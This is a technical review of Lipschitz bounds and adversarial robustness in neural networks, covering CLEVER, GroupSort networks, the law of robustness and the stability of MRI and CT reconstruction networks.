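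A small region makes the problem easier, because many ReLUs don't switch within it and need no variable a. Finding units that stay off also gives a local bound that is quick to compute. In the first layer, a change of L2 length at most r can raise a unit's input by at most ‖w‖r, where w is its weight vector. If the unit's input at x is below −‖w‖r, the unit stays off throughout the ball of radius r around x, so we can delete its row from W₁ and its column from W₂ before computing the spectral norms. For example, if W₁ = diag(10, 1), W₂ is the identity and the first unit stays off, the product bound falls from 10 to 1. In 2021, Huang and colleagues made local bounds fast enough to compute during training.

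Later work looked for ways to tell when an upper bound is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) used semidefinite programming to derive an upper bound on the local constant, with a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The calculation is intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) uses quadratic constraints with integer variables to obtain lower and upper bounds, and gives conditions under which both equal the exact constant.

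### CLEVER and estimates from sampled gradients

None of the semidefinite or exact methods could handle a large ImageNet network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reached that scale by giving up a guaranteed bound. Their CLEVER robustness score uses the local certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko, but estimates the steepest slope of the predicted class's lead from random points in a ball around the image.

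For each image and target class, Weng and colleagues computed the gradient of the lead at 512,000 random points, in 500 batches of 1,024, and kept the largest gradient norm from each batch. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that if the maximum of many independent samples has a limiting distribution, it belongs to one of three families. They chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper limit a:

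P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a.

They fitted a, b and c to the 500 batch maxima and used a as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the lead divided by a, capped at the radius of the ball.

The fitted curves passed a standard statistical test for nearly all images, but a good fit to the sampled slopes can't rule out a steeper region that the samples missed. If such a region fills a billionth of the ball, there is about a 99.95% chance that 512,000 random points will all miss it.

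The study's own results contain errors of this kind. For 25% of the images tested on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, with the least likely class as the target, the L2 score was larger than the adversarial change found by a strong attack, so the estimated safe distance was certainly too large. The share was at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks, and Weng and colleagues noted that the excess on Inception-v3 was usually small.

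*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error could be much larger. Goodfellow put a step before a fragile network to round every pixel to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the picture, but it makes the network's output flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between levels. The sampled gradients are all zero, so CLEVER gives the network the best possible score. CLEVER's theory doesn't apply to a function with jumps, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps. This makes the function Lipschitz, and the ramps can be made so narrow that the chance of sampling a point on one is as small as desired.

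Goodfellow wrote that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. He also warned that rounding inside the computer can hide gradients without anyone intending it, for example when a sigmoid saturates. CLEVER can't detect this, so its user can't tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can allow for it. CLEVER uses the network's outputs before the final sigmoid or softmax, which avoids saturation there. For a rounding step, they proposed calculating the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network by reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3. For random target classes, the average CLEVER score fell from 0.356 to 0.262, so the hidden gradients no longer inflated it.

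The reply covers rounding steps that the designer knows about, but the corrected score leaves out the jumps that rounding adds. With 3 bits per channel, when a pixel just below a threshold rises by one brightness level, its rounded value jumps by 32. An attacker can use these jumps, which the substituted gradient leaves out. The correction also doesn't make sampling more likely to reach a steep region of the network itself.

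Sampling, gradient search and power iteration all give lower estimates of a Lipschitz constant, so none of them can certify a prediction. Lower estimates do help in judging how tight an upper bound is. For the MNIST network in the table above, the sampled slopes show that the true constant is at least 9.69, so no method could lower the bound of 14.56 by more than about a third.

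## 2018 to 2026: Whether a small Lipschitz constant costs accuracy

A certificate needs a small proven Lipschitz constant, and bounds computed after training are often too loose to give one. The alternative is to limit the norm of each layer during training, which keeps the product bound small. Networks trained this way tended to lose accuracy, which suggested that functions with small slopes could not separate real classes. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that the loss came from the method of limiting the norms, not from the small constant.

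They trained an MNIST network with 500 hidden units and added a multiple of its product bound to the loss. A moderate penalty enlarged the region they could certify. A stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving certification. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were failing to fit the data. Adding layers helped little.

### The absolute value function

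The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, and a small ReLU network computes it exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both matrices by √2 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes |x|/2, and its margins and certified radii are half as large as they could be.

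Huster and colleagues proved that, for the L-infinity norm, no ReLU network of any depth can compute |x| with a product of layer Lipschitz constants below 2. In this norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of its matrix. That is 1 for the column and 2 for the row, so the product is again 2. Their proof uses the "intrinsic variability" of the slope along a line, which is the total change in slope plus the absolute values of the slope at the two ends. A straight line of slope 1 has variability 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, and |x| has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

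A ReLU never increases the variability. For example, if it cuts off a tail of slope s, it adds a slope change of s but removes an end slope of s. A linear layer multiplies the variability by at most the layer's norm. A network with product bound k therefore has variability of at most 2k. The function |x| has variability 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so any network that computes it has a product bound of at least 2. Functions with more corners require a larger bound. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has variability 18 + 1 + 1 = 20, so the product bound is at least 10, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1.

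Huster and colleagues extended this limit to the L2 norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest row sum. That assumption fails for the column (1, 1), which has a spectral norm of √2 and a largest row sum of 1, so the L2 case needed its own proof.

### Gradient norm and GroupSort

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) gave that proof and a remedy. They considered networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations act on each entry separately, never decrease and have slopes of at most 1. They proved that if the gradient of such a network has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear.

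The reason is that no layer can lengthen the gradient, so none may shorten it if the network is to keep full slope. The output weights are fixed, and a unit in the last hidden layer with a nonzero output weight shortens the gradient whenever its slope is below 1. Each such unit must therefore have slope 1 at almost every input, which makes it linear. The last two linear layers then act as one, and the same argument applies to the layer below. A ReLU network with these constraints is therefore linear if it has full slope at almost every input.

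Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's entries into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, called MaxMin, it turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges entries, so the gradient keeps its length, but the order depends on the input, so the function isn't linear. MaxMin represents the absolute value without any loss:

x → (x/√2, −x/√2) → (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2) → |x|.

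The weight matrices are the column (1, −1)/√2 and the row (1, −1)/√2. Both have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is exact.

To compare activation functions, Anil and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between their average outputs on two sets of points. They chose the points so that the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone of slope 1, which achieves a difference of exactly 1. One of the activation functions, FullSort, sorts the whole layer as one group.

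| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Greater depth barely helped the ReLU networks, as the theorem would suggest. The effect was milder on real data. When Anil and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with a Lipschitz limit of 10, the ReLU network's steepest slopes were closer to 8, while the GroupSort network's were much nearer to 10.

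They also proved that if a network with these spectral norm limits has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. This supports using orthogonal layers because they let a network use all of the slope its Lipschitz limit allows, a reason that doesn't depend on treating the condition number as a measure of fragility.

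### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

Ordinary approximation theorems for neural networks don't help here, because their constructions use large weights. Anil and colleagues proved a version for 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output. It applies to any class of such functions that meets two conditions:

- If f and g are in the class, so are max(f, g) and min(f, g).
- For any points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ‖x − y‖, some function in the class equals a at x and b at y.

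Such a class can approximate any 1-Lipschitz target g to within any error e > 0 on a closed and bounded region. For any two points x and y in the region, the class contains a function that agrees with g at both. If x is held fixed, the minimum of these functions over finitely many well-chosen points y equals g at x and stays below g + e everywhere. The maximum of these minimums over finitely many well-chosen points x then lies between g − e and g + e everywhere.

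GroupSort networks meet the second condition because a linear function can pass through the two values. They meet the first because two networks can run side by side and have their outputs sorted. For L2 inputs, this construction requires each row of the first matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to sum to at most 1. Stacking two matrices on top of each other doesn't change their rows, so the combined network obeys the same limits. But stacking can raise the spectral norm from 1 to √2, as it does when two entries of 1 form the column (1, 1). Anil and colleagues therefore left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norm limits can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though in practice they had found no function that these networks failed to approximate.

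The two norms also differ in which layers preserve the length of every change. A rotation by 45 degrees preserves every L2 length, but its rows are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so it can enlarge an L-infinity change by a factor of 1.41. The only square matrices that preserve all L-infinity lengths are those that just reorder the entries or flip their signs. A layer that mixes its inputs and has an L-infinity constant of 1 must therefore shrink some changes. The approximation theorem still covers L-infinity, but it doesn't limit how large the network has to be.

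Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, showed that ReLU itself is good enough if the network has the right connections. They studied residual layers, which add a correction to their input, of the form

x → x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The Jacobian is I − τWᵀDW, where D marks the active units. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1, hence between −1 and 1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz. With τ = 2, b = 0 and W = (−1, 1)/√2, it gives

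(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)),

which is exactly (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)). The limit on ReLU networks doesn't apply because the input also bypasses the activation.

Murari and colleagues proved that networks of these layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, if width and depth can grow. The result puts no explicit limit on the first linear layer. It requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. They therefore designed a second architecture with norm limits on every layer and extra linear maps between the residual layers. For d inputs, a width of d + 3 is enough, or 3,075 for a small colour image, but the depth needed has no limit. Their guarantee that the network is 1-Lipschitz doesn't yet extend to networks with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

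### How far apart the classes are

A network that can represent every 1-Lipschitz function is useful for certification only if some such function separates the data with large margins. Huster and colleagues pointed out that if images of different classes are always more than c apart, a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c can classify all of them correctly and withstand every change smaller than c/2. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in L2 distance from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance is 2.29, about 16 times the usual test radius of 36/255.

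Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distances in four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack budget |
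|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figures leave out three of the 73,257 training images, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack budget, so an attacker can't reach the same point from two different classes.

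Yang and colleagues turned this into an existence theorem. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to class i)/r,

and predict the class with the lowest score. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so f_y stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. For CIFAR-10, the smallest training distance gives r = 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

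From this they concluded that robustness and accuracy aren't inherently in conflict, contrary to several earlier papers. They blamed the training methods. Networks trained with the most robust methods they tested, including adversarial training, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods.

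The theorem assumes that the classifier knows every possible image in each class. With only the training images, the same formula becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which can be wrong even when the classes are far apart. For example, a test image of a cat might be 0.3 from the nearest training image of a dog and 0.5 from the nearest training image of a cat, so the rule would label it a dog. Huster and colleagues likewise expected their own function to generalise poorly.

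*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and proves that every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% over the family. An algorithm can easily learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy, because the sign of one input entry always gives the label. But an attacker can change that entry, so a robust classifier has to rely on the others. The result shows that well-separated classes don't guarantee that training can find a robust classifier, though it doesn't show that photographs behave the same way.

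### The loss and the trade-off

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argued that a Lipschitz limit by itself does not reduce a classifier's accuracy. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L has constant 1. Rescaling the scores doesn't move the decision boundary, so both networks have the same predictions and adversarial examples. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can only fit by memorising them.

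This argument is correct, but certification requires a known Lipschitz constant, and dividing by a loose bound on it shrinks the margins more than necessary. GroupSort and similar designs are useful because they avoid this.

For two classes, the best score for a given decision boundary is the signed distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The most accurate boundary is unknown, so training has to find both the boundary and the margins.

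Béthune and colleagues traced much of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. For a score f(x) and a label y of 1 or −1, the usual cross-entropy loss is

log(1 + exp(−T y f(x))),

where T is called the temperature and is normally 1. An ordinary network can reduce this loss by enlarging its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can't, because its score can't exceed the distance to the boundary.

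With T = 1 and scores near 0.1, the loss is only exp(0.1), or about 1.1, times as steep for an image misclassified by 0.1 as for one classified correctly by 0.1. Enlarging a correct margin therefore reduces the loss almost as much as correcting a mistake. With T = 100, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000, so misclassified images have far more influence on training.

As T approaches zero, training maximises the average of y f(x), which counts wrong predictions as negative margins. The result can be inaccurate even if the classes are easy to separate. For example, two equally common classes might lie on a line, with 60% of the negative class at 0 and 40% at 2, and 40% of the positive class at 1 and 60% at 3. A 1-Lipschitz zigzag function can classify every example correctly, but its average margin is then below 0.6. The line f(x) = x − 0.5 has an average margin of 0.7, the largest any 1-Lipschitz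 function can reach, but it misclassifies the examples at 2, which are 20% of the data. Béthune and colleagues proved that in other cases the error can come arbitrarily close to 50%.

With a suitable loss temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature improved accuracy but reduced certified radii. The constraint therefore allows high accuracy, but a decision boundary that bends closely around difficult examples results in smaller certified radii. The best possible compromise depends on the data.

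### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, identified another possible cost of a small Lipschitz constant, which is the number of parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples with d inputs each. Their theorem says that, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least

(γ/√v) × √(nd/p).

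Here v is the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label at a given input. The model's mean squared error on the training data is at most v − γ. For example, if the true labels are 1 and −1 and a random 10% have the wrong sign, the best prediction is 0.8 or −0.8 and v is 0.36. A training error below 0.36 means the model has fitted some of the noise.

Because the model has to match labels of a fixed size, dividing its output by L doesn't get around the law. The theorem also assumes that the parameters aren't enormous and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Its main assumption about the data is isoperimetry, which requires every L-Lipschitz function to stay close to its average on most inputs:

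P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

for some constant c. This holds for points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The first coordinate of such a point can be anything from −1 to 1, but in 3,072 dimensions its typical size is only 0.018. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, for instance one per class.

The proof starts with a single function f, chosen before seeing the data, and labels that are 1 or −1 at random. To fit them, f must be near 1 at about half of the inputs and near −1 at the other half. By isoperimetry, f can't take both values often, and the rarer one has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance of fitting all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the model can represent N different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most about

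N × exp(−nd/L²).

A good fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters, each specified to limited precision, can represent N functions, where log N is roughly proportional to p. Replacing log N with p and solving for L gives a lower bound of about √(nd/p).

For n = 50,000 examples with d = 3,072 inputs each, nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 1.5 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10, and a constant near 1 would require about 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness takes only about n parameters, so smoothness raises the requirement by a factor of d.

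The bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are at least 1 apart with high probability, so one can place a smooth bump of height y_i at each x_i without overlap. This function fits every label, has a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d, and needs n(d + 1) numbers to store the points and labels. With fewer parameters, one can first project the points onto p/n dimensions. This brings the points closer together, so the bumps become steeper, at the rate the law gives.

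Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions instead of 784, the law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that it would require 10 to 100 billion, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

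They called these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension. They assumed a value about a hundredth of the 200,000 pixel values in an image, but also cited an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension. For their count of 14 million images, 40 dimensions would require only 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. They noted that the scale of the data also matters and can make a small region behave as if it had more dimensions.

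The theorem gives a number of parameters that is necessary but not sufficient, so a model that has enough may still be steep. It concerns models that fit noise, so stopping training before that point can avoid the constraint. It also constrains only the maximum slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope, so a small network could still be smooth around most test images, where a local certificate would apply.

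### Later versions of the law

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/p), smaller than the bound under isoperimetry by a factor of √d. They suggested that about n parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, and noted that researchers had robustly fitted the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a million parameters. But a weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters suffice. For data that satisfy isoperimetry, a smooth fit still requires about nd parameters.

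They also proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), which holds however many parameters the model has. When n points lie in a d-dimensional ball, some neighbours are only about n^(−1/d) apart, and a model needs a steep slope to fit different noisy labels at such points. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 2.95 in 10. More data can therefore force a steeper fit, but the increase is negligible unless the effective dimension is low.

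Bubeck and Sellke had left open how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two for squared error. If an attacker can move each input by up to r, an L-Lipschitz model's error under attack on the training data is at most

(√E + Lr)²,

where E is its clean training error. On new data, the expected error is at least v, because no model can predict the noise. With v = 0.36, E = 0.04, L = 1 and r = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 in training but at least 0.36 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted the noise can therefore look much more robust in training than it is.

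More and colleagues then showed that, over all L-Lipschitz functions, the n^(1/d) bound has the same order for robust error as for clean error. When they consider only functions with small error, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. Their analysis covers every bounded L-Lipschitz function, whatever its number of parameters, so it doesn't determine whether larger networks are more robust on new data.

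## 2019 to 2025: Inverse problems and the smallest singular value

Images of different classes are usually far apart, so an accurate classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant. For some inverse problems this is impossible. An inverse problem is the task of recovering an unknown image x from measurements

y = Ax + e,

where A is a known matrix and e is noise. If A shrinks the difference between two images, a method that recovers this difference has to enlarge it again, which also enlarges the noise. For example, if A = diag(1, 0.01), the exact inverse is diag(1, 100), so an error of 0.01 in the second measurement becomes an error of 1 in the recovered image. A large condition number did not reliably make classifiers fragile, but here it affects sensitivity directly.

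Accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is an extreme case. An MRI scanner measures Fourier coefficients, which give the strength of each wave pattern in the image, and an accelerated scan saves time by measuring only some of them. A 256 by 256 image has 65,536 coefficients. If the scanner measures a quarter of them, A sends 49,152 perpendicular directions to zero, and these span its null space (kernel). The other singular values are all 1, because the suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves length. The pseudo-inverse condition number is therefore 1, even though A erases three quarters of the directions.

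### Why accuracy forces sensitivity

Suppose a method f recovers two images x and x′ from their noiseless measurements, each to within an error of δ. Let D be the distance between the images and η the distance between their measurements. By the triangle inequality,

D ≤ ‖x − f(Ax)‖ + ‖f(Ax) − f(Ax′)‖ + ‖f(Ax′) − x′‖ ≤ δ + Lη + δ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. Rearranging gives

L ≥ (D − 2δ)/η.

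With D = 1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 80. This bound holds for any training method or architecture, because the proof uses only the accuracy of f. If the two images differ along the direction that A stretches least, then η = σₙD, and exact recovery requires L ≥ 1/σₙ, which is the condition number of A when σ₁ = 1. If η = 0, the two images have identical measurements, and no method can recover both.

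Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, described this conflict between accuracy and stability and traced it to the kernel of A. Suppose an image with a tumour and the same image without it are 0.4 apart, but their measurements differ by only 0.005. A method that recovers both to within 0.005 has a Lipschitz constant of at least (0.4 − 0.01)/0.005 = 78. The same argument explains false but realistic details, which Gottschling and colleagues call hallucinations. Noise of size η can turn the measurements of a healthy patient into those of a patient with a tumour, and a method that recovers the tumour accurately will then show one that isn't there.

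The bound applies only to pairs of images that f recovers well. A method can be both stable and accurate on a restricted set of images if A keeps those images apart. Compressed sensing uses this idea and assumes that images are sparse, meaning that a few numbers describe them in a suitable form. Its theorems guarantee an error of at most C times the size of the noise. If the measurements of two sparse images are η apart, their midpoint is η/2 from each, so the reconstruction from the midpoint is at most Cη/2 from each image. The images are therefore at most Cη apart, and the lower bound on L never exceeds C.

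A classifier of ordinary photographs has an easier task because its input is the image itself. A classifier that had to detect the tumour from the scanner's measurements would face the same difficulty as the reconstruction method, because the measurements would be almost identical with and without the tumour.

### The case that networks are unstable

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six trained networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT). They looked for a small change r to the image that would change the reconstruction as much as possible, usually by gradient ascent on

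½‖f(A(x + r)) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²,

where λ controls how heavily the search penalises large changes. They showed severe artefacts in four of the networks. With a network called Deep MRI, changes almost invisible in the original image gradually turned a good reconstruction into an unrecognisable one. The smallest change was the most worrying, because its artefacts looked like plausible anatomy. A classical method based on sparsity reconstructed the same altered images without visible damage.

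Their second test added small details, such as card symbols and letters, and checked whether the networks preserved them. Deep MRI did, even though its training images contained no such symbols, but a CT network trained only on ellipses lost all of them. The third test gave five of the networks more measurements than they had trained on. Three became less accurate, one stopped improving, and only Deep MRI improved.

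Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods. They found this paradoxical because stable methods already existed, and a reconstruction method can depend continuously on its input, whereas a classifier must jump between classes. But they optimised the tiny changes only against the networks. The classical method therefore withstood changes designed to disrupt other methods, which is much weaker evidence of stability than withstanding the changes that would affect it most.

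### The case that networks are as stable as classical methods

In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) attacked both neural networks and a classical method, total-variation (TV) minimisation, which finds an image that fits the measurements and has few changes between neighbouring pixels. TV minimisation has no explicit formula to differentiate, so they wrote out the steps of its solver and calculated gradients through them. For each method, they searched for the noise of a given L2 size that caused the largest L2 error.

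They trained more than 25 networks. The table compares TV minimisation with two of them: U-Net, which cleans up a rough initial reconstruction, and ItNet, which alternates this cleanup with steps that make the image fit the measurements more closely. The ellipse images are artificial, and the knee scans come from fastMRI, a public collection. The table gives noise as a percentage of the measurements and error as a percentage of the image.

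| Images | Adversarial noise | TV error | U-Net error | ItNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses | 0% | 0.44% | 2.94% | 1.45% |
| Ellipses | 0.5% | 2.51% | 4.27% | 2.81% |
| Ellipses | 8% | 20.72% | 20.41% | 18.98% |
| Knees | 0% | 8.39% | 8.18% | 7.08% |
| Knees | 2.5% | 12.96% | 9.84% | 9.20% |

TV minimisation did best on ellipses with little noise, as expected, since these images nearly match its assumption. At the highest noise levels, both networks were at least as accurate, even though Genzel and colleagues had tuned TV minimisation to the noise. Deliberate noise caused much larger errors than random noise for every method. On ellipses, 8% random noise gave errors of 5.52% for TV and 2.50% for ItNet, and the attack made these about four and eight times as large.

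These figures would be too optimistic if the attacks had missed worse perturbations. Genzel and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove their attacks optimal, but the attacks did reveal instability in networks trained on noiseless measurements. On MNIST digits, the error of an ItNet trained this way grew sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, while the error of the version trained with random noise did not. Genzel and colleagues suggested that a lack of training noise might explain the earlier instabilities, but it can't explain all of them, because AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks that Antun and colleagues tested, was trained on noisy measurements.

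The choice of measurements also affects robustness. When Genzel and colleagues switched from Fourier coefficients on lines through the centre to the vertical lines of the original fastMRI challenge, both TV minimisation and a network produced line-shaped artefacts under attack. The new pattern measured more coefficients, about 23% instead of 17%, but left some vertical image features closer to the null space. This agrees with the lower bound, which depends on the differences that A preserves between images.

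A stable reconstruction method also didn't protect a classifier that used its output. Genzel and colleagues separately trained a network to classify reconstructed digits. Small changes to the measurements made it misclassify digits that people could still recognise, whether the reconstruction came from TV minimisation or a network.

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, by Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), helps reconcile the two studies. The researchers attacked four reconstruction methods separately on ten knee scans: two trained networks, a network that needs no training data and a classical sparsity method. Every method was vulnerable to the attack designed for it. Changes designed for U-Net had only a mild effect on the classical method, as Antun and colleagues had found, but changes designed for the classical method also had only a mild effect on U-Net.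 Darestani and colleagues declined to rank the methods by robustness because their search might have found the worst case for one method and missed it for another.

### How the choice of norm changes the comparison

An average error over the whole image can hide a false detail. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2022), in *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI*, therefore looked for changes to the measurements that would damage a small part of the image, and measured the damage by its largest pixel value. Their attacks on TV minimisation created bright spikes. The altered measurements already contained a faint spike, which the reconstruction enlarged by a factor roughly equal to the number of possible Fourier coefficients divided by the number measured. This ratio was 9.4, 6.0 and 3.1 for three sampling patterns.

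A short calculation explains the factor. A spike of height h in one pixel contributes equally to all N Fourier coefficients. If the scanner measures only m of them, setting the others to zero gives an image whose peak is hm/N. A method that recovers the original spike raises the peak from hm/N to h, a factor of N/m. In L2 length the factor is only √(N/m), about 2.4 when N/m is 6. The method is sensitive because it can recover real spikes and can't distinguish them from noise that produces the same measurements.

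The same attack had a much weaker effect on two networks trained with noisy measurements, except at very low noise levels. But Alaifari and colleagues note that training with noise makes networks worse at recovering features unlike those in the training data. These networks may therefore be stable partly because they no longer recover some details. An unusual lesion could be one of those details, so the results of a stability test need to be considered together with a test of what the method can recover.

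The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Genzel and colleagues said they were not claiming that every network is stable, and their results don't contradict the lower bound, which applies only when a method recovers two images with similar measurements. The two sides still disagree about how often such pairs matter in practice and whether trained networks are typically unstable. These questions were still unresolved in 2026, when *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* concluded that state-of-the-art methods were highly unstable and could easily be made to add false structures.

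### Too little sensitivity

A network can also shrink differences that it ought to preserve. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that one could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden activations. The network then gives the same answer even though the image now belongs to another class. The visibly altered 0 in Singh and colleagues' experiments was an earlier sign of the same insensitivity.

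Jacobsen and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but doesn't require it to use all the evidence. For example, if the top stroke alone separates the 7s from the 1s in a training set, the network can ignore the rest of the digit. A change to the ignored part can then alter the true class without affecting the prediction.

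Limiting sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the attack to classifiers with certificates. They made changes within the certified radius that led people to assign a different class, so the certificates, though mathematically correct, guaranteed the wrong answer.

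On MNIST, this becomes unavoidable by a radius of 0.4, because the closest training images of different classes are only 0.737 apart in the L-infinity norm. If a classifier keeps its prediction constant within 0.4 of both images, the two regions overlap, so both images must receive the same class and at least one prediction is wrong. The problem can also arise at smaller radii, because a digit can become ambiguous or change its class before it matches any image in the dataset. Only people can judge when this happens. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), for instance, labeled each of 500 altered digits with the most common answer from ten participants.

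### Invertible and bi-Lipschitz networks

An invertible network gives different outputs for any two different inputs, so in principle it loses no information. But it can shrink the difference between two inputs so much that a computer can no longer recover it. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem in commonly used architectures.

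One common type of layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

s(a) × b + t(a),

where s and t are learned functions and s is never zero. To invert the layer, one subtracts t(a) and divides by s(a). If s(a) is 0.5, the inverse doubles any error in the second part, and 20 such layers can enlarge an error about a million times.

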